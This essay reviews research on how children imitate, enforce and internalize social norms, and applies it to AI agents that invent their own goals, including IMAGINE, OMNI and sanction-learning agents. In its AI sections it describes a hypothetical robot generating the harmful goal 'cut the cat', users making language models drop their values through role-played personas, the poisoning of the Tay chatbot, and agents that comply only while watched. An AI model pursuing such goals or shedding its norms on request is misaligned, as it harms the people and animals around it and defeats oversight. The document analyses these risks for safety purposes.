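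A child can do any of these without the others. A toddler can copy a gesture without knowing what it is for, and a ten-year-old can know a rule and still break it when the teacher isn't looking. Most of the famous experiments test copying and rule enforcement, and they show little about whether a child follows a rule when she is alone.

### Copying a movement, or seeing its point

In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff published a study in which 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and switch on a lamp with her forehead. A week later, two-thirds of them did the same. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király found this puzzling, because infants of that age can usually tell a sensible way of doing something from a silly one. They suspected that the infants had noticed the adult's hands were free and thought the forehead might work better, since she had chosen not to use her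 hands.

In 2002 Gergely and his colleagues reported an experiment in which an adult lit a lamp with her head, sometimes while pretending to be cold and holding a blanket around herself with both hands. When her hands were free, 69 per cent of the infants later used their own heads to light the lamp, compared with 21 per cent when her hands were occupied. The researchers concluded that infants adopt the aim of lighting the lamp, but copy the odd means only if the adult seems to have had a reason for choosing it.

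Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suggested that the sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket simply distracts infants. They repeated the experiment with 58 infants and added two conditions. In one, the adult wrapped herself up at the start of a five-minute warm-up, so the infants had time to get used to her. In the other, her hands were free but two red smiley faces stood on the table.

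| What the infants saw | Infants who used their heads |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Hands occupied, blanket new | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Hands occupied, blanket familiar | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Hands free, smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The original difference appeared again, but it disappeared once the blanket was familiar, even though the adult's hands were just as occupied. Infants who weigh reasons should have copied least in that condition, because they had longer to see that the adult could not use her hands. The smiley faces reduced copying, as the distraction account predicts, but not significantly. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, 10 of 20 children copied when the adult's hands were covered and 4 of 10 when they were visible. Those groups are small, but the difference is in the opposite direction from what Gergely's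 account predicts.

Head-touching is therefore poor evidence that one-year-olds judge other people's reasons, and not much better evidence that they adopt other people's aims. Every infant Beisert and colleagues tested also touched the lamp by hand, which could mean they had adopted the adult's aim of lighting it, but a lamp that lights up is attractive whether or not an adult wanted it lit.

### Copying steps that do nothing

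Three-year-olds copy more than they need to. When a box is transparent and the useless steps are obvious, children tend to copy those steps anyway, while chimpanzees leave them out. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named this habit in *The hidden structure of overimitation* and tried hard to stop children from doing it.

They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. An experimenter tapped a plastic jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur, then asked which actions he "had to do" and which were silly. He praised the children for correct answers. Next he took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, again with some useless steps. He told each child to get the turtle out however she wanted, and left the room.

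The training mostly failed to stop the children from copying useless actions. The odds that a child would operate a useless part were 5, 22 and 147 times higher, depending on the object, than among 62 children who had never watched the adult. The children who did best in training copied as much as the rest. In a further experiment, the experimenter warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to leave it out. They copied about as often as the children who had no warning.

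Lyons and colleagues also tested the first group after the study had apparently ended. The experimenter, pretending to be in a hurry, asked each child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying did not fall significantly for two of the objects. It fell sharply for the third, but the children still operated the useless part four times as often as children who had never seen anyone do so.

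Their explanation is that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on a strange object as necessary to make it work. This is usually a safe assumption, since few people can work out a new appliance by looking at it. The children seem to have attended to the adult's steps rather than the exact movements. While opening one object, the adult needlessly turned a metal basket by an awkward handle on top, and 78 per cent of the children who copied this step used an easier grip.

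However, a child might also keep a useless step because she thinks that everyone ought to perform it and that leaving it out is a mistake. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) distinguish this normative explanation from the causal one. A child who thinks that turning the basket is the proper way to open the cage will turn it even when nobody is watching, and a warning about silly actions won't stop her, because she doesn't think the step is silly. The turtle experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

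Results with older children suggest that they copy useless actions for reasons other than confusion about causes. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62 per cent of the children copied a useless action at least once even though the objects were familiar, and older children copied more. Children who copied an action later rated it as more irrational than children who had not, which suggests they knew it was unnecessary.

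Children can copy unnecessary steps without trying to please an experimenter. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had a confederate, posing as a visitor, open it with some unnecessary steps. Most of the children and adults who watched then copied every one of those steps. Overimitation probably has several causes, and ignorance about the object probably matters most when the object is new.

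### Enforcing a rule on a puppet

To find out whether a child thinks an action is required of everyone, psychologists watch what she does when somebody else gets it wrong. *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) reports two studies in which an experimenter taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. After they had played for a while, a puppet worked by a second experimenter asked to join in and made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet made the same movement in a context where it broke no rule.

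According to *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, three-year-olds and, to some extent, two-year-olds protested at a puppet's mistakes in normative language, with phrases like "That's not how it's done!" rather than "I don't like that". The children lost nothing through the mistakes, so they were not defending a turn or a toy. The control condition makes it unlikely that they were merely objecting to an odd movement.

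The adult in such experiments had often introduced the action as "the way it goes", which comes close to stating a rule. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, dropped the teaching manner and the normative wording, and the children still treated the actions as things one could do rightly or wrongly. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2016), three-year-olds saw an adult do something only once, with no sign in her words or behaviour that it was the expected way to act. They still inferred a norm, and some enforced it on others. Toddlers may have a simpler form of the same tendency, since Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, found that 18-month-olds corrected people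 who departed from a game the infants had learned with an adult.

Children find it easier to scold a puppet than an adult. In *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions*, 46 children aged three to six saw an adult commit a moral transgression. Only 16 protested, and half of those just hinted at it. Another 17 looked uneasy or angry but kept quiet, so a child who says nothing may still see that a rule was broken. Older children protested no more than younger ones overall, but only the older ones said outright that the act was wrong.

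A child's protest does not prove that the child understands norms, because the child may simply want the game to carry on as before. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) examines how much the puppet experiments can show. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises a separate objection about the kind of rule involved. Some rules create the activity they govern, so that someone who moves a pawn backwards, for instance, is no longer playing chess. The paper argues that such rules are not social norms, and that in natural play children negotiate what is acceptable as they go along.

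That objection is fair against the claim that a three-year-old who corrects a puppet understands what obligation is, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that she applies the rule to others as well as to herself. *The emergence of human prosociality* reports that by the age of three, children also protest outside games, when someone destroys or throws away another person's property.

### Keeping the rule when nobody is there

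Children can enforce a rule without wanting to keep it themselves. To study whether children want to comply, Grazyna Kochanska and Nazan Aksan (1995) watched about a hundred mothers with their two- and three-year-olds in situations such as tidying up toys or leaving attractive objects alone. They called it committed compliance when children took up a request eagerly, as if it were their own idea, and situational compliance when children co-operated only as long as their mothers kept prompting them. Children who showed committed compliance were more likely to respect their mothers' wishes when left alone. Situational compliance was not associated with keeping the rule alone.

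A child who tidies willingly and one who tidies only because she is told to may both end up with a tidy room, so a researcher who records only whether the toys are in the box will miss the difference. The evidence linking willing tidying to leaving forbidden toys alone and to gentle mothering is correlational. An easy-going temperament may make a child cheerful about tidying, unlikely to touch a forbidden toy, and easier for her mother to treat gently.

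Kochanska's group later followed children from two-parent families from about age two to nearly seven. Those who had best internalized their parents' rules between 25 and 52 months saw themselves as more moral at 67 months, and their parents and teachers rated them as better adjusted at 80 months. Because internalization was measured first, it is less likely to have resulted from the later good behaviour, but temperament or a calm household could still have produced both.

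Children can also know a rule without wanting to follow it. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a 2026 study of the Congo Basin, cites an experiment in which German children aged six to nine could share something with another child. They were more likely to share when told they could share as they thought they should than when told they could share as they wished. Since the choice was the same in both cases, at least some of these children must have known a norm that they did not follow when left to their own preferences.

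### Vygotsky on playing by the rules

Vygotsky thought that children first enjoy following rules in play. In a 1933 lecture, published in English in 1967 as *Play and Its Role in the Mental Development of the Child*, he argued that make-believe has rules too, because a child who imagines a situation has to act in keeping with it. A girl who plays at being a mother must act as mothers act, or the game fails.

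His example is a pair of sisters, aged five and seven, who decide to play at being sisters. In ordinary life they are sisters without thinking about it, but in the game being sisters becomes a rule they follow. They set out to show that they are sisters by holding hands, dressing and talking alike, and remarking on what belongs to them and not to other people.

Children also follow the rules of make-believe against their impulses. A child who would gladly eat a sweet leaves it alone because it stands for something inedible in the game. A boy playing a guard stays at his post when he would rather run off with the others. They do this voluntarily and could stop at any moment. Rules usually keep a child from having what she wants, but in play she enjoys the game because she gives up what she wants at that moment. Vygotsky compared this with Piaget's distinction between rules that a child accepts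 on an adult's authority and rules that she helps to set and keeps of her own accord. He thought the second sort came from make-believe, and that make-believe leads on to games like chess, where the rules are explicit and the imaginary battle has almost disappeared.

*Taking Fiction Seriously* (Rakoczy, 2008) gives some experimental support to the idea that pretence has rules. A child and an adult set up a make-believe scene, and a puppet joined in with acts that either fitted the scene or contradicted it. Two- and three-year-olds protested at the contradictory acts. The experiment concerned what children demand of others, so it did not test Vygotsky's stronger claim about what they can demand of themselves.

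The stronger claim implies that pretending should improve self-control, but the evidence for that is weak. In *The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development*, Angeline Lillard and colleagues (2013) reviewed research on whether pretend play is crucial to developing an ability, one of several ways to develop it, or a by-product of whatever does develop it. For self-control and social skills, they judged that the evidence leaned against a crucial role but did not show which of the other two possibilities was right. They also found little support for strong claims about creativity or intelligence.

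Even so, Vygotsky's description of what happens during the game could be right. A boy playing a guard may stand still for longer than he would on request, yet be no better at standing still the next day. His account of where self-imposed rules begin is harder to defend, because if play is the source of this ability, the ability should also show up outside play. His successors also qualified that account. They came to think that children need adults to help them develop rich role play, by suggesting themes and keeping the players to their parts. They also noted that in some traditional societies children learn adult work directly and do less role play. If those children also learn to govern themselves, make-believe can be only one of the ways to learn it.

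Children at play also make rules that have nothing to do with roles, such as following the spiral path to the stickers, which they could have ignored. By age five, they create their own norms when they have to play an unfamiliar game together.

### Loopholes, and rules that nobody holds

On the playground, children's progress from copying adults to sharing their rules looks less steady than these studies might suggest. *All the fun stuff, the teachers say, 'that's dangerous!'*, a systematic review of research on play at school, quotes Danish pupils who go into the forbidden bushes whenever the teacher on duty looks away. Pupils in England, told to keep off the grass of the sports field, walked along its edge with one foot on the grass and the other on the tarmac.

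Going into the bushes is plain disobedience. The children on the edge of the grass were cleverer, since they had not quite broken the rule but had not done what the school wanted either. Sophie Bridgers, Laura Schulz and Tomer Ullman (2021) study such behaviour in its own right in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*. Someone who exploits a loophole understands the request but acts on a reading she knows was not intended. This suits people who want to avoid both complying and the trouble that comes with refusing.

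To exploit a loophole, a child has to understand what the rule is for. A child who doesn't know that "keep off the grass" is meant to protect the grass might put one foot on it by accident. To do it as a joke, or to have an answer ready when the teacher objects, she has to know what the teacher meant. Loopholes are therefore good evidence that children can understand another person's aim without adopting it, which the lamp and the turtles could not show. They also suggest that correct behaviour doesn't prove a child has accepted a rule, since she may only be staying within its wording.

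Children also make the opposite error and infer rules that do not exist. The three-year-olds who inferred a norm from a single action were enforcing one that nobody held. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* calls them "promiscuous normativists". Older children similarly treat habits as rules. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, describes research in which children aged 4 to 13 learned that members of a group commonly listened to one kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and explained why with remarks such as "that's not allowed".

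Adults do this too. In a survey in 30 European countries, people tended to find questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, more justifiable the more common they thought it was. A child who guesses that what people do is what they ought to do will often be right, particularly about greetings, clothes and table manners. But because she infers norms this way rather than simply absorbing adults' views, she will sometimes defend a rule that would surprise the adults around her.

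What children learn also depends on where they grow up. Heyes reports that at age three, children in China help people according to how those people have treated others, whereas children in Germany do so at five. According to the Congo Basin study, children's generosity begins to differ more across societies between the ages of about seven and ten. Differences in teaching probably explain some of this variation. In some places, adults reason with children about fairness over a picture book, while in others children learn to share mainly by doing it, from infancy and in play. When asked to explain what a character will do, Japanese children refer more to rules and situations, and less to the character's thoughts, than children in Europe and North America do. Accounts of how children take on rules that are based on puppet experiments in a few laboratories may therefore describe only one of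 several routes.

### Shared intentions, or reward and punishment

Michael Tomasello, who worked on the puppet experiments, argues that norms depend on a human capacity to share intentions. When a toddler and her grandfather roll a ball to each other, each sees the game as something "we" are doing together. They therefore expect things of each other, and if the grandfather wanders off, she may try to bring him back. On this account, the "we" grows at around age three from a particular partner to a whole group. A rule is then how *we* do things, so it applies to the child, the puppet and anyone else who joins in.

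Tomasello thinks hearing language is not enough to produce this capacity, because language depends on it. A word is a convention, and to learn "ball" from her grandfather, a child has to attend to the ball with him and understand that he is telling her something about it. Once children can do this, language gives people a way to state norms, argue over them and pass them on.

Very young children can enforce rules that don't affect them, as this theory would predict. It is less clear how shared intentions explain obligation. Two people can roll a ball together without either thinking that the other *must* go on, and the step from "we are doing this" to "you have to" most needs explaining.

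Heyes thinks that early norm-following needs no special capacity for norms. She divides norm-related behaviour into compliance, enforcement and commentary (what people say about right and wrong). She argues that young children comply through the same reward learning that teaches them to reach for toys. A child who gives something away may get a hug, and can also learn to give by watching another child get a hug for it. After enough repetition, the act itself becomes pleasant. A Victorian child might at first have stood up when an adult came in to get smiles and avoid scolding, and later because standing felt right.

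This lets Heyes explain why children keep some rules when no one is watching, since by then the reward is attached to the action itself. The usual view is instead that children obey because they fear punishment. Heyes's account also predicts the eager compliance that Kochanska and Aksan saw, without assuming that the child has adopted her mother's goal.

Heyes explains enforcement partly by familiarity. People and other animals tend to like what they have met before and find the unexpected unpleasant. A child who has just seen an adult put a block in one place is uncomfortable when the puppet puts it in another, and may also feel she is about to miss the approval that usually follows copying an adult. She says "No!" or "must" because she has learned that these "pushy words" get people to stop. Heyes adds that the children in the single-action experiments had seen one person do one thing once,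 which is little evidence of how a group behaves. She writes that if their protests did express an understanding of norms, that understanding was "perverted".

The control condition in Rakoczy's 2008 experiment is the main obstacle to this reading, because the puppet made the same movement there and it should have been about as unfamiliar. Heyes can reply that familiarity depends on the circumstances, and that a strange move is more jarring in the middle of a game where the child expects a different one. That is possible, but the more her account relies on what the child expects *in this game*, the less it differs from the claim that the child knows the rules.

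Heyes proposes experiments that could settle the question. An experimenter might make the puppet's wrong action as familiar as the right one, or reward the child beforehand for doing the opposite of what adults do. If familiarity and reward cause the protest, the child should protest less in the first case and, in the second, object when the puppet copies the adult. If the child is applying a rule, neither change should make much difference. Heyes presents these experiments as work still to be done and her theory as a hypothesis to test.

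Reward and punishment are only part of her account. She thinks that from middle childhood, children begin to reason about what others expect, in terms of what is allowed, required or forbidden, and that they learn to think this way largely through conversation. Language therefore has a larger role in her theory than in Tomasello's, where the essential capacity comes before language.

She has some evidence for this. Parents who use more words like "must" and "should" have children who use more of them. Six-year-olds, who usually miss the moral of a story, can find it once they have to explain the story to an adult. The quality of 10- to 15-year-olds' conversations with parents and friends about moral questions predicts how their moral reasoning develops, especially when the other person asks for the child's opinion and checks their own understanding of it. The story result is the strongest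 evidence, because the researchers had the children do the explaining and observed the effect. The other findings are correlations, and a talkative, thoughtful family could pass on its vocabulary and moral concerns in many ways besides conversation.

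## Keeping the goals that machines invent within social norms

Children take years to learn other people's rules, and meanwhile somebody is usually nearby to object when they try something they shouldn't. An autotelic agent, which makes up its own goals, would need some equivalent. Sigaud and colleagues write that a machine that decided what to do with no regard for people's needs would be useless, "perhaps even dangerous". They propose that people influence its choices as they influence a child's, by teaching it while it continues to choose for itself. But their checklist for a teachable agent has no item about learning what not to do, though "sensitivity to social signals" might include responding to disapproval.

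### What an agent inherits with its words

In their 2022 programme, Colas and colleagues argue that agents that develop in contact with people will learn human norms, values and customs, which they could never learn alone. Agents learn these partly through vocabulary. Someone watching a robot play comments on things she cares about, such as the cat or the red cup, and ignores nearly everything else, such as the angle of the robot's elbow. Her words also reflect her culture's categories. An agent that builds goals from her descriptions picks up these categories and interests, so the goals it invents tend to involve things that matter to her. Colas and colleagues conclude that IMAGINE's new goals are both novel and "appropriate".

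The argument is right about relevance. A person can recognise "grow green tree" as a goal and might even want the result, which is not true of a random arrangement of pixels. But Colas and colleagues use "appropriate" to mean that the goals respect the regularities of language, and a sentence can respect those regularities while describing something nobody should do.

Recombining people's descriptions of harmless actions can produce a harmful goal. Suppose a kitchen robot that works like IMAGINE has heard three descriptions of things it has done: "wash the apple", "cut the apple" and "wash the cat". The first two differ by one word, so the substitution rule treats "wash" and "cut" as interchangeable and turns "wash the cat" into "cut the cat", the only new goal the three sentences yield. The new goal is good English, and a robot with a knife could achieve it.

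The rest of the design would then help the robot succeed. Its reward function has learned from apples that cutting leaves a thing in pieces, so it would also reward the robot for cutting a cat into pieces. IMAGINE learned to water trees through the same kind of generalisation.

The owner's reaction would not help either. The reward function that Colas and colleagues gave IMAGINE treats a known goal as failed when the partner does not mention it. Failure means only that the thing did not happen, and the agent cannot record that it should not have happened. If the horrified owner says nothing, the robot learns nothing about cutting cats, because her silence counts only against goals she has described before. If she says "you cut the cat", she gives the robot an example of success and adds the goal to its list.

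IMAGINE's partner also sets out whatever a goal requires, so a partner that followed its program would fetch a cat and a knife. A human helper would refuse, and that would stop the robot as long as it depended on her to bring things. But the robot would learn only that no cat was available, not that its goal was unacceptable.

Colas and colleagues could fairly reply that nobody proposes to train a robot on only three sentences, and that their programme calls for rich social worlds in which people also scold, warn and tell stories. In making that reply, they would concede that descriptions of what happened are not enough. The agent also needs a source of language that contains prohibitions, and a reason to act on them.

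### Asking a language model

Language models are the obvious source of social norms for autotelic agents, which set their own goals. Developers train these models on encyclopaedias, forums, books and subtitles, and Colas and colleagues call them "(imperfect) cultural models" because that text is full of people's values, norms and customs. An agent could consult one for common sense, predictions of what an action will lead to, or advice when it is stuck. For example, a model would very probably answer no if asked whether a kitchen robot should cut the cat.

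*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much a language model's common sense helps. A 2016 paper on AI safety described a cleaning robot that should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone. The task looked hard because an engineer would have had to write that distinction into the reward function. A language model can already predict which of the two somebody will come back for, and its user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

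A model that can state a norm may still not follow it, however. Leibo and colleagues add that a user can often get a language model to drop its values by asking it to, or by describing a character for it to play, whether righteous or psychopathic. They also argue that systems trained to imitate human language are less likely to have alien goals than systems trained by reinforcement. That argument was fair in 2024, but developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning to the imitation, so training on human text does not guarantee restraint.

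Colas and colleagues warn that language models pass on false information and harmful biases, so an agent that relied on them could do harm and reinforce stereotypes. Culture also narrows what a learner tries. It helps to know that knives are in kitchens, but belief in an earth-centred universe delayed the acceptance of a sun-centred one. They therefore want agents to think critically, as children learn to do, by checking the model's output against their own experience and editing it.

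It makes sense for an agent to check what people tell it about where they keep knives, but a rule against cutting cats is harder to check, because no experiment could show it to be mistaken. The agent could learn whether the rule holds only from how people respond, so even a critical agent needs people around who object.

Text also goes out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses training a model on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, such as those in children's stories, and using it to steer a learning agent towards acceptable behaviour. Stories appeal as a source because adults tell them partly to pass on norms, but stories only ten years old may contain ideas about parenting that people have since dropped, and a robot that learned from them could help keep those ideas going.

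### Interesting goals and permitted goals

A language model can also judge goals before an agent practises them. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) designed *OMNI* to stop agents from wasting time on tasks that are learnable but dull. An agent that follows its learning progress could rearrange silverware for ever, because it can get better at each new arrangement. OMNI first weights each task by learning progress. It then gives a language model (GPT-3 in some experiments, GPT-4 in others) a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and prompts it to predict which of the others people would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the weights of the tasks judged boring by 0.001.

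One test used a version of Crafter without hunger or monsters. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. Across their experiments, agents using OMNI did better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

OMNI selects tasks that are learnable and interesting, and Zhang and colleagues take "interesting" to mean roughly worthwhile and new. Cutting the cat is learnable and certainly different from washing apples. The language model might still rate it lower, since it learned what counts as worthwhile from people. But the prompt calls for as many interestingly different skills as possible, and the Crafter test could not show how the model treats forbidden goals, because collecting wood and making tools don't violate social norms.

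The multiplier is also wrong for this purpose. If all the interesting and boring tasks in the Crafter test offered equal learning progress, the agent would still pick a boring one about once in 170 choices. That rate hardly matters when the task is only boring, but an agent should never choose to cut a cat. Zhang and colleagues do not present OMNI as a safety measure, and they say the benefits they foresee depend on first solving the problems of AI safety.

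In its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the language model invents the tasks as well as judging them. It consults an archive of what the agent has learned and failed to learn, then describes the next task in ordinary language. The tasks are simulated, so a forbidden act hurts nobody, but it could if a robot used the same skills in a real kitchen. Engineers could easily have the model also check whether each task is allowed. That check would be only as reliable as the model, so they would have to test it on tasks that people actually forbid. *MAGELLAN* (2025) also lacks such a check. It selects goals by expected learning progress, which could rise as steadily for cutting cats as for cutting bread.

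### Learning rules from punishment

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020) studied how agents learn what a group forbids, using a foraging game in which some berries were poisonous. The poison took effect late, so agents had trouble connecting their illness with what they had eaten. When other agents punished anyone who ate those berries, the penalty came sooner, and the group benefited.

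When the researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry, agents learned to punish offenders and to comply faster and more stably, and had better outcomes in the middle stages of training. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, likewise found that such pointless rules can help a group learn to enforce and follow norms in general, presumably by giving it more practice. Children's habit of enforcing rules that nobody holds might be useful in the same way, though we can't infer from a berry game that this is why they do it.

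The designers of these games chose the taboos, whereas *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) lets the rules emerge. In one of its two games, agents live in a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone eats better if the group settles on one. But half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey after eating, so others can see what it has been doing. Agents can zap a neighbour. One zap freezes the victim briefly, and a second soon afterwards takes away 10 points.

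Vinitsky and colleagues made two additions to ordinary reinforcement learning. First, every agent receives a record of all the zaps, and of all the occasions when one agent could have zapped another and did not, which count as approval. Each agent uses the record to train its own network, $\Psi$, which estimates the probability that the group would punish what the agent is looking at. Second, each agent gets an extra reward, $\Omega$, for punishing as the group does:

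$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not zap} \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$, so punishing the wrong agent cost more than punishing the right one earned.

Over 20 runs of the berry game, groups with these additions planted more of a single colour, which covered over half the field on average. They also earned more total reward than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. They zapped about as often as ordinary learners, so the gain must have come from whom they zapped. However, some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Early in training, their members had happened to plant blue and punish those who didn't, and the extra reward strengthened this pattern.

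This is good evidence that agents can learn a shared rule from one another's disapproval, but the method would work badly in the case of the cat. In the second game, where agents clean up pollution, the group's earnings rose early and then fell if $\Psi$ kept learning, so the designers froze it after 50 million steps. They suspect that once a group has eliminated a behaviour, the network gets no new examples of it and forgets that it was wrong. People rarely break the most serious prohibitions, so a robot that learned only from punishments would learn least about the rules that matter most. It would also mistake a timid bystander's silence for approval.

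The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues also get the extra reward only for punishing. They avoid planting the wrong colour because they expect to be zapped. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* separates people who comply with a norm as an end in itself from those who comply for some further reason, such as fear of punishment, and suggests measuring the difference by how much compliance depends on outside reward. By that measure, the agents enforce the norm partly for its own sake but follow it to avoid punishment. A household robot would be safer if it followed norms for their own sake and enforced them for some further reason.

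A learner can also infer rules without seeing any punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents work out a group's rules by watching its experienced members. Newcomers learn the rules quickly, and the rules persist as members come and go. A group that starts with no rules can also converge on shared ones.

A made-up example shows how such an inference can work. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rule forbids picking fruit from a certain tree, and that without a rule a hungry passer-by would pick some half the time. If five people walk past without picking any, the chance that there is a rule rises to 78 per cent. Now suppose the possible rule forbids cutting cats, which a passer-by would do perhaps one time in a hundred even if it were allowed. After five people leave the cat alone, the estimate rises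 only from 10 per cent to 10.5. Restraint is evidence of a rule only when people are tempted to do the thing, and an agent that invents its own goals will arrive at some that nobody else is tempted to pursue.

The 2024 experiments also leave open why an agent would obey the rules it has inferred. Its designers suggest that agents might learn to expect punishment, which would again make prudence the reason to obey.

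### Appropriate in one place and not in another

Leibo and colleagues build a general theory on sanctions, meaning any words or acts that convey approval or disapproval. In their account, a norm exists among strangers when a community's customary approval and disapproval encourage some behaviour or discourage its opposite. They doubt that people share a set of deep values that a machine could learn once and for all. They think that societies hold together because people have ways of settling disagreements, and that a shared sense of what is appropriate prevents many conflicts.

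This handles the example of cutting a cat better than a flat ban would, because vets cut cats in surgery. "Cut the rabbit" is a normal cooking instruction in some households and unthinkable in others. Whether a robot may pursue such a goal depends on where it is, whom it works for and what its role is, and the wording of the goal doesn't include that information. Leibo and colleagues make the same complaint about chatbots, which often lack information about whether they are part of a search engine or a tool for writing comedy.

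They propose systems that keep learning from the people they serve. A disapproval button would be too crude, so they would have software detect approval and disapproval in the tone of what people write, or detect when a user gives up on a conversation. A system serving an online forum could also learn from which members the moderators banned and how members correct one another. They would still write down some rules, which work well for broad prohibitions such as "don't insult users" but badly for finer points. People also cannot state some norms exactly, such as how close to stand to somebody.

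Learning from everyone is dangerous. A group of users deliberately taught the chatbot Tay to speak offensively. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system should judge which users to trust and should not act on a new norm until the norm has passed safety tests. They also foresee a shortage of teachers, a problem parents seldom have with their own children. A community's chatbot benefits everyone in it, so each member has a reason to leave correcting it to someone else.

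This is still a proposal, and it concerns chatbots and other tools more than machines that choose their own goals. It also shifts the conflict between norms to one between communities and the suppliers of the underlying models. If every community can adjust its own system, an extremist network can tell its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. Leibo and colleagues would make suppliers responsible for basic safeguards, but they admit that there is no single answer to when a supplier should overrule a community.

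Voting is another way to settle such conflicts. In one experiment, people played a small economic game and voted on how to redistribute the proceeds. Researchers trained a network to predict the votes and a learning agent to maximise them, and the policy the agent found won a majority among new players. This shows that a machine can find a rule most people will accept, though the rule also binds the minority who voted against it.

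### What children have that agents lack

Children's norm learning has a counterpart in some of these systems, but in pieces, and no one system has them all.

| In children | In agents |
|---|---|
| Adults correct them | Leibo and colleagues propose it for chatbots; IMAGINE's partner only describes |
| They see others protest at a rule-breaker | The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues learn from public punishments |
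| They infer rules from what others do | Agents do this in the 2024 work on Bayesian rule induction |
| They feel bound by an activity they share with someone | No real counterpart |
| They want to belong | A fixed reward for punishing as the group does |

The berry-planting agents depend on one another, but each seeks its own berries and none has agreed to anything. If Tomasello is right that obligation grows out of doing things together as "we", they lack the basis for it. Colas and colleagues allow for this when they write that exposure to culture may not be enough, and that designers may have to build in something like shared intentions. The fixed reward is also a poor substitute for wanting to belong, because the group cannot cast the agent out or welcome it back, and the agent gains nothing from being liked.

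If Heyes is right, artificial agents are missing less, because she explains young children's compliance with norms and enforcement of them by ordinary learning. But she attributes much of that enforcement to a liking for the familiar, which is a problem for autotelic agents because designers often reward them for novelty or surprise. An agent that disliked the unfamiliar enough to keep to custom might stop exploring, whereas children defend the rules of existing games and still invent new ones.

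Recent work on norms and machines mostly concerns cooperation on a shared task. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) states its main finding in its title, and much of the research it cites is about self-driving cars. Knowing who gives way at a junction helps a car, but its passenger has already chosen the destination. Fitting in with other people while pursuing a goal is a different ability from giving up a goal because they would object to it.

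None of these experiments combines an agent that invents its own goals with a partner who forbids some of them. Researchers could test this combination in IMAGINE's Playground. The partner would describe results as before but would also object to a few, such as feeding the lion. The agent would then imagine new goals, some similar to the forbidden ones, and the researchers would count how often it tried those and how often it needlessly avoided harmless ones. If the agent fed the lion as soon as the partner left, it would have learned only to expect objections, like the children in Kochanska and Aksan's study who tidied up only while their mothers kept prompting them.

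### Whether upbringing is the right model

Sceptics can object that children are a poor model for machines even if the experiments succeed. A child depends on the people who scold her and cares what they think, but scolding affects a program only if its designers have turned it into a number. A user may also be able to persuade the program to adopt a different persona. Leibo and colleagues suggest that machines might sanction one another by withholding data, computing power or network access, which has little to do with childhood. They also consider giving some AI systems legal personhood, as companies have, so that the law can punish them.

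Designers can still borrow ideas despite this objection, since public disapproval helped the berry planters even though they are nothing like children. But the objection does undermine the reassuring version of the analogy, in which a machine that learns among people will turn out decent because most children do. Machines may also stop learning mainly from people. Leibo and colleagues warn that as machines produce more of the text that developers use to train later machines, their norms could drift away from human values, especially if people cannot sanction them.

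Well-raised people also break norms. They cut polite conversation short when they are in a hurry, and do not repay a lavish gift with a more lavish one when they cannot afford it. A robot that perfectly inherited human norms, and the human readiness to weigh them against convenience, would be about as reliable as an ordinary adult. That may be too low a standard, because a manufacturer can sell a million copies of the same robot, and a lapse caused by its training would appear in all of them.

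People sometimes break norms for good reasons, as Rosa Parks did to weaken an unjust one. The groups that settled on blue berries would have benefited if a few members had been willing to take the punishment for planting red or green. But an agent that chooses which norms to break might break the one that protects the cat. Leibo and colleagues point out that lone rule-breakers often fail, because a norm changes only when many people change what they punish. While machines' judgement about norms has been tested so little, it makes sense to let them argue against a rule but have them follow it until people change it.
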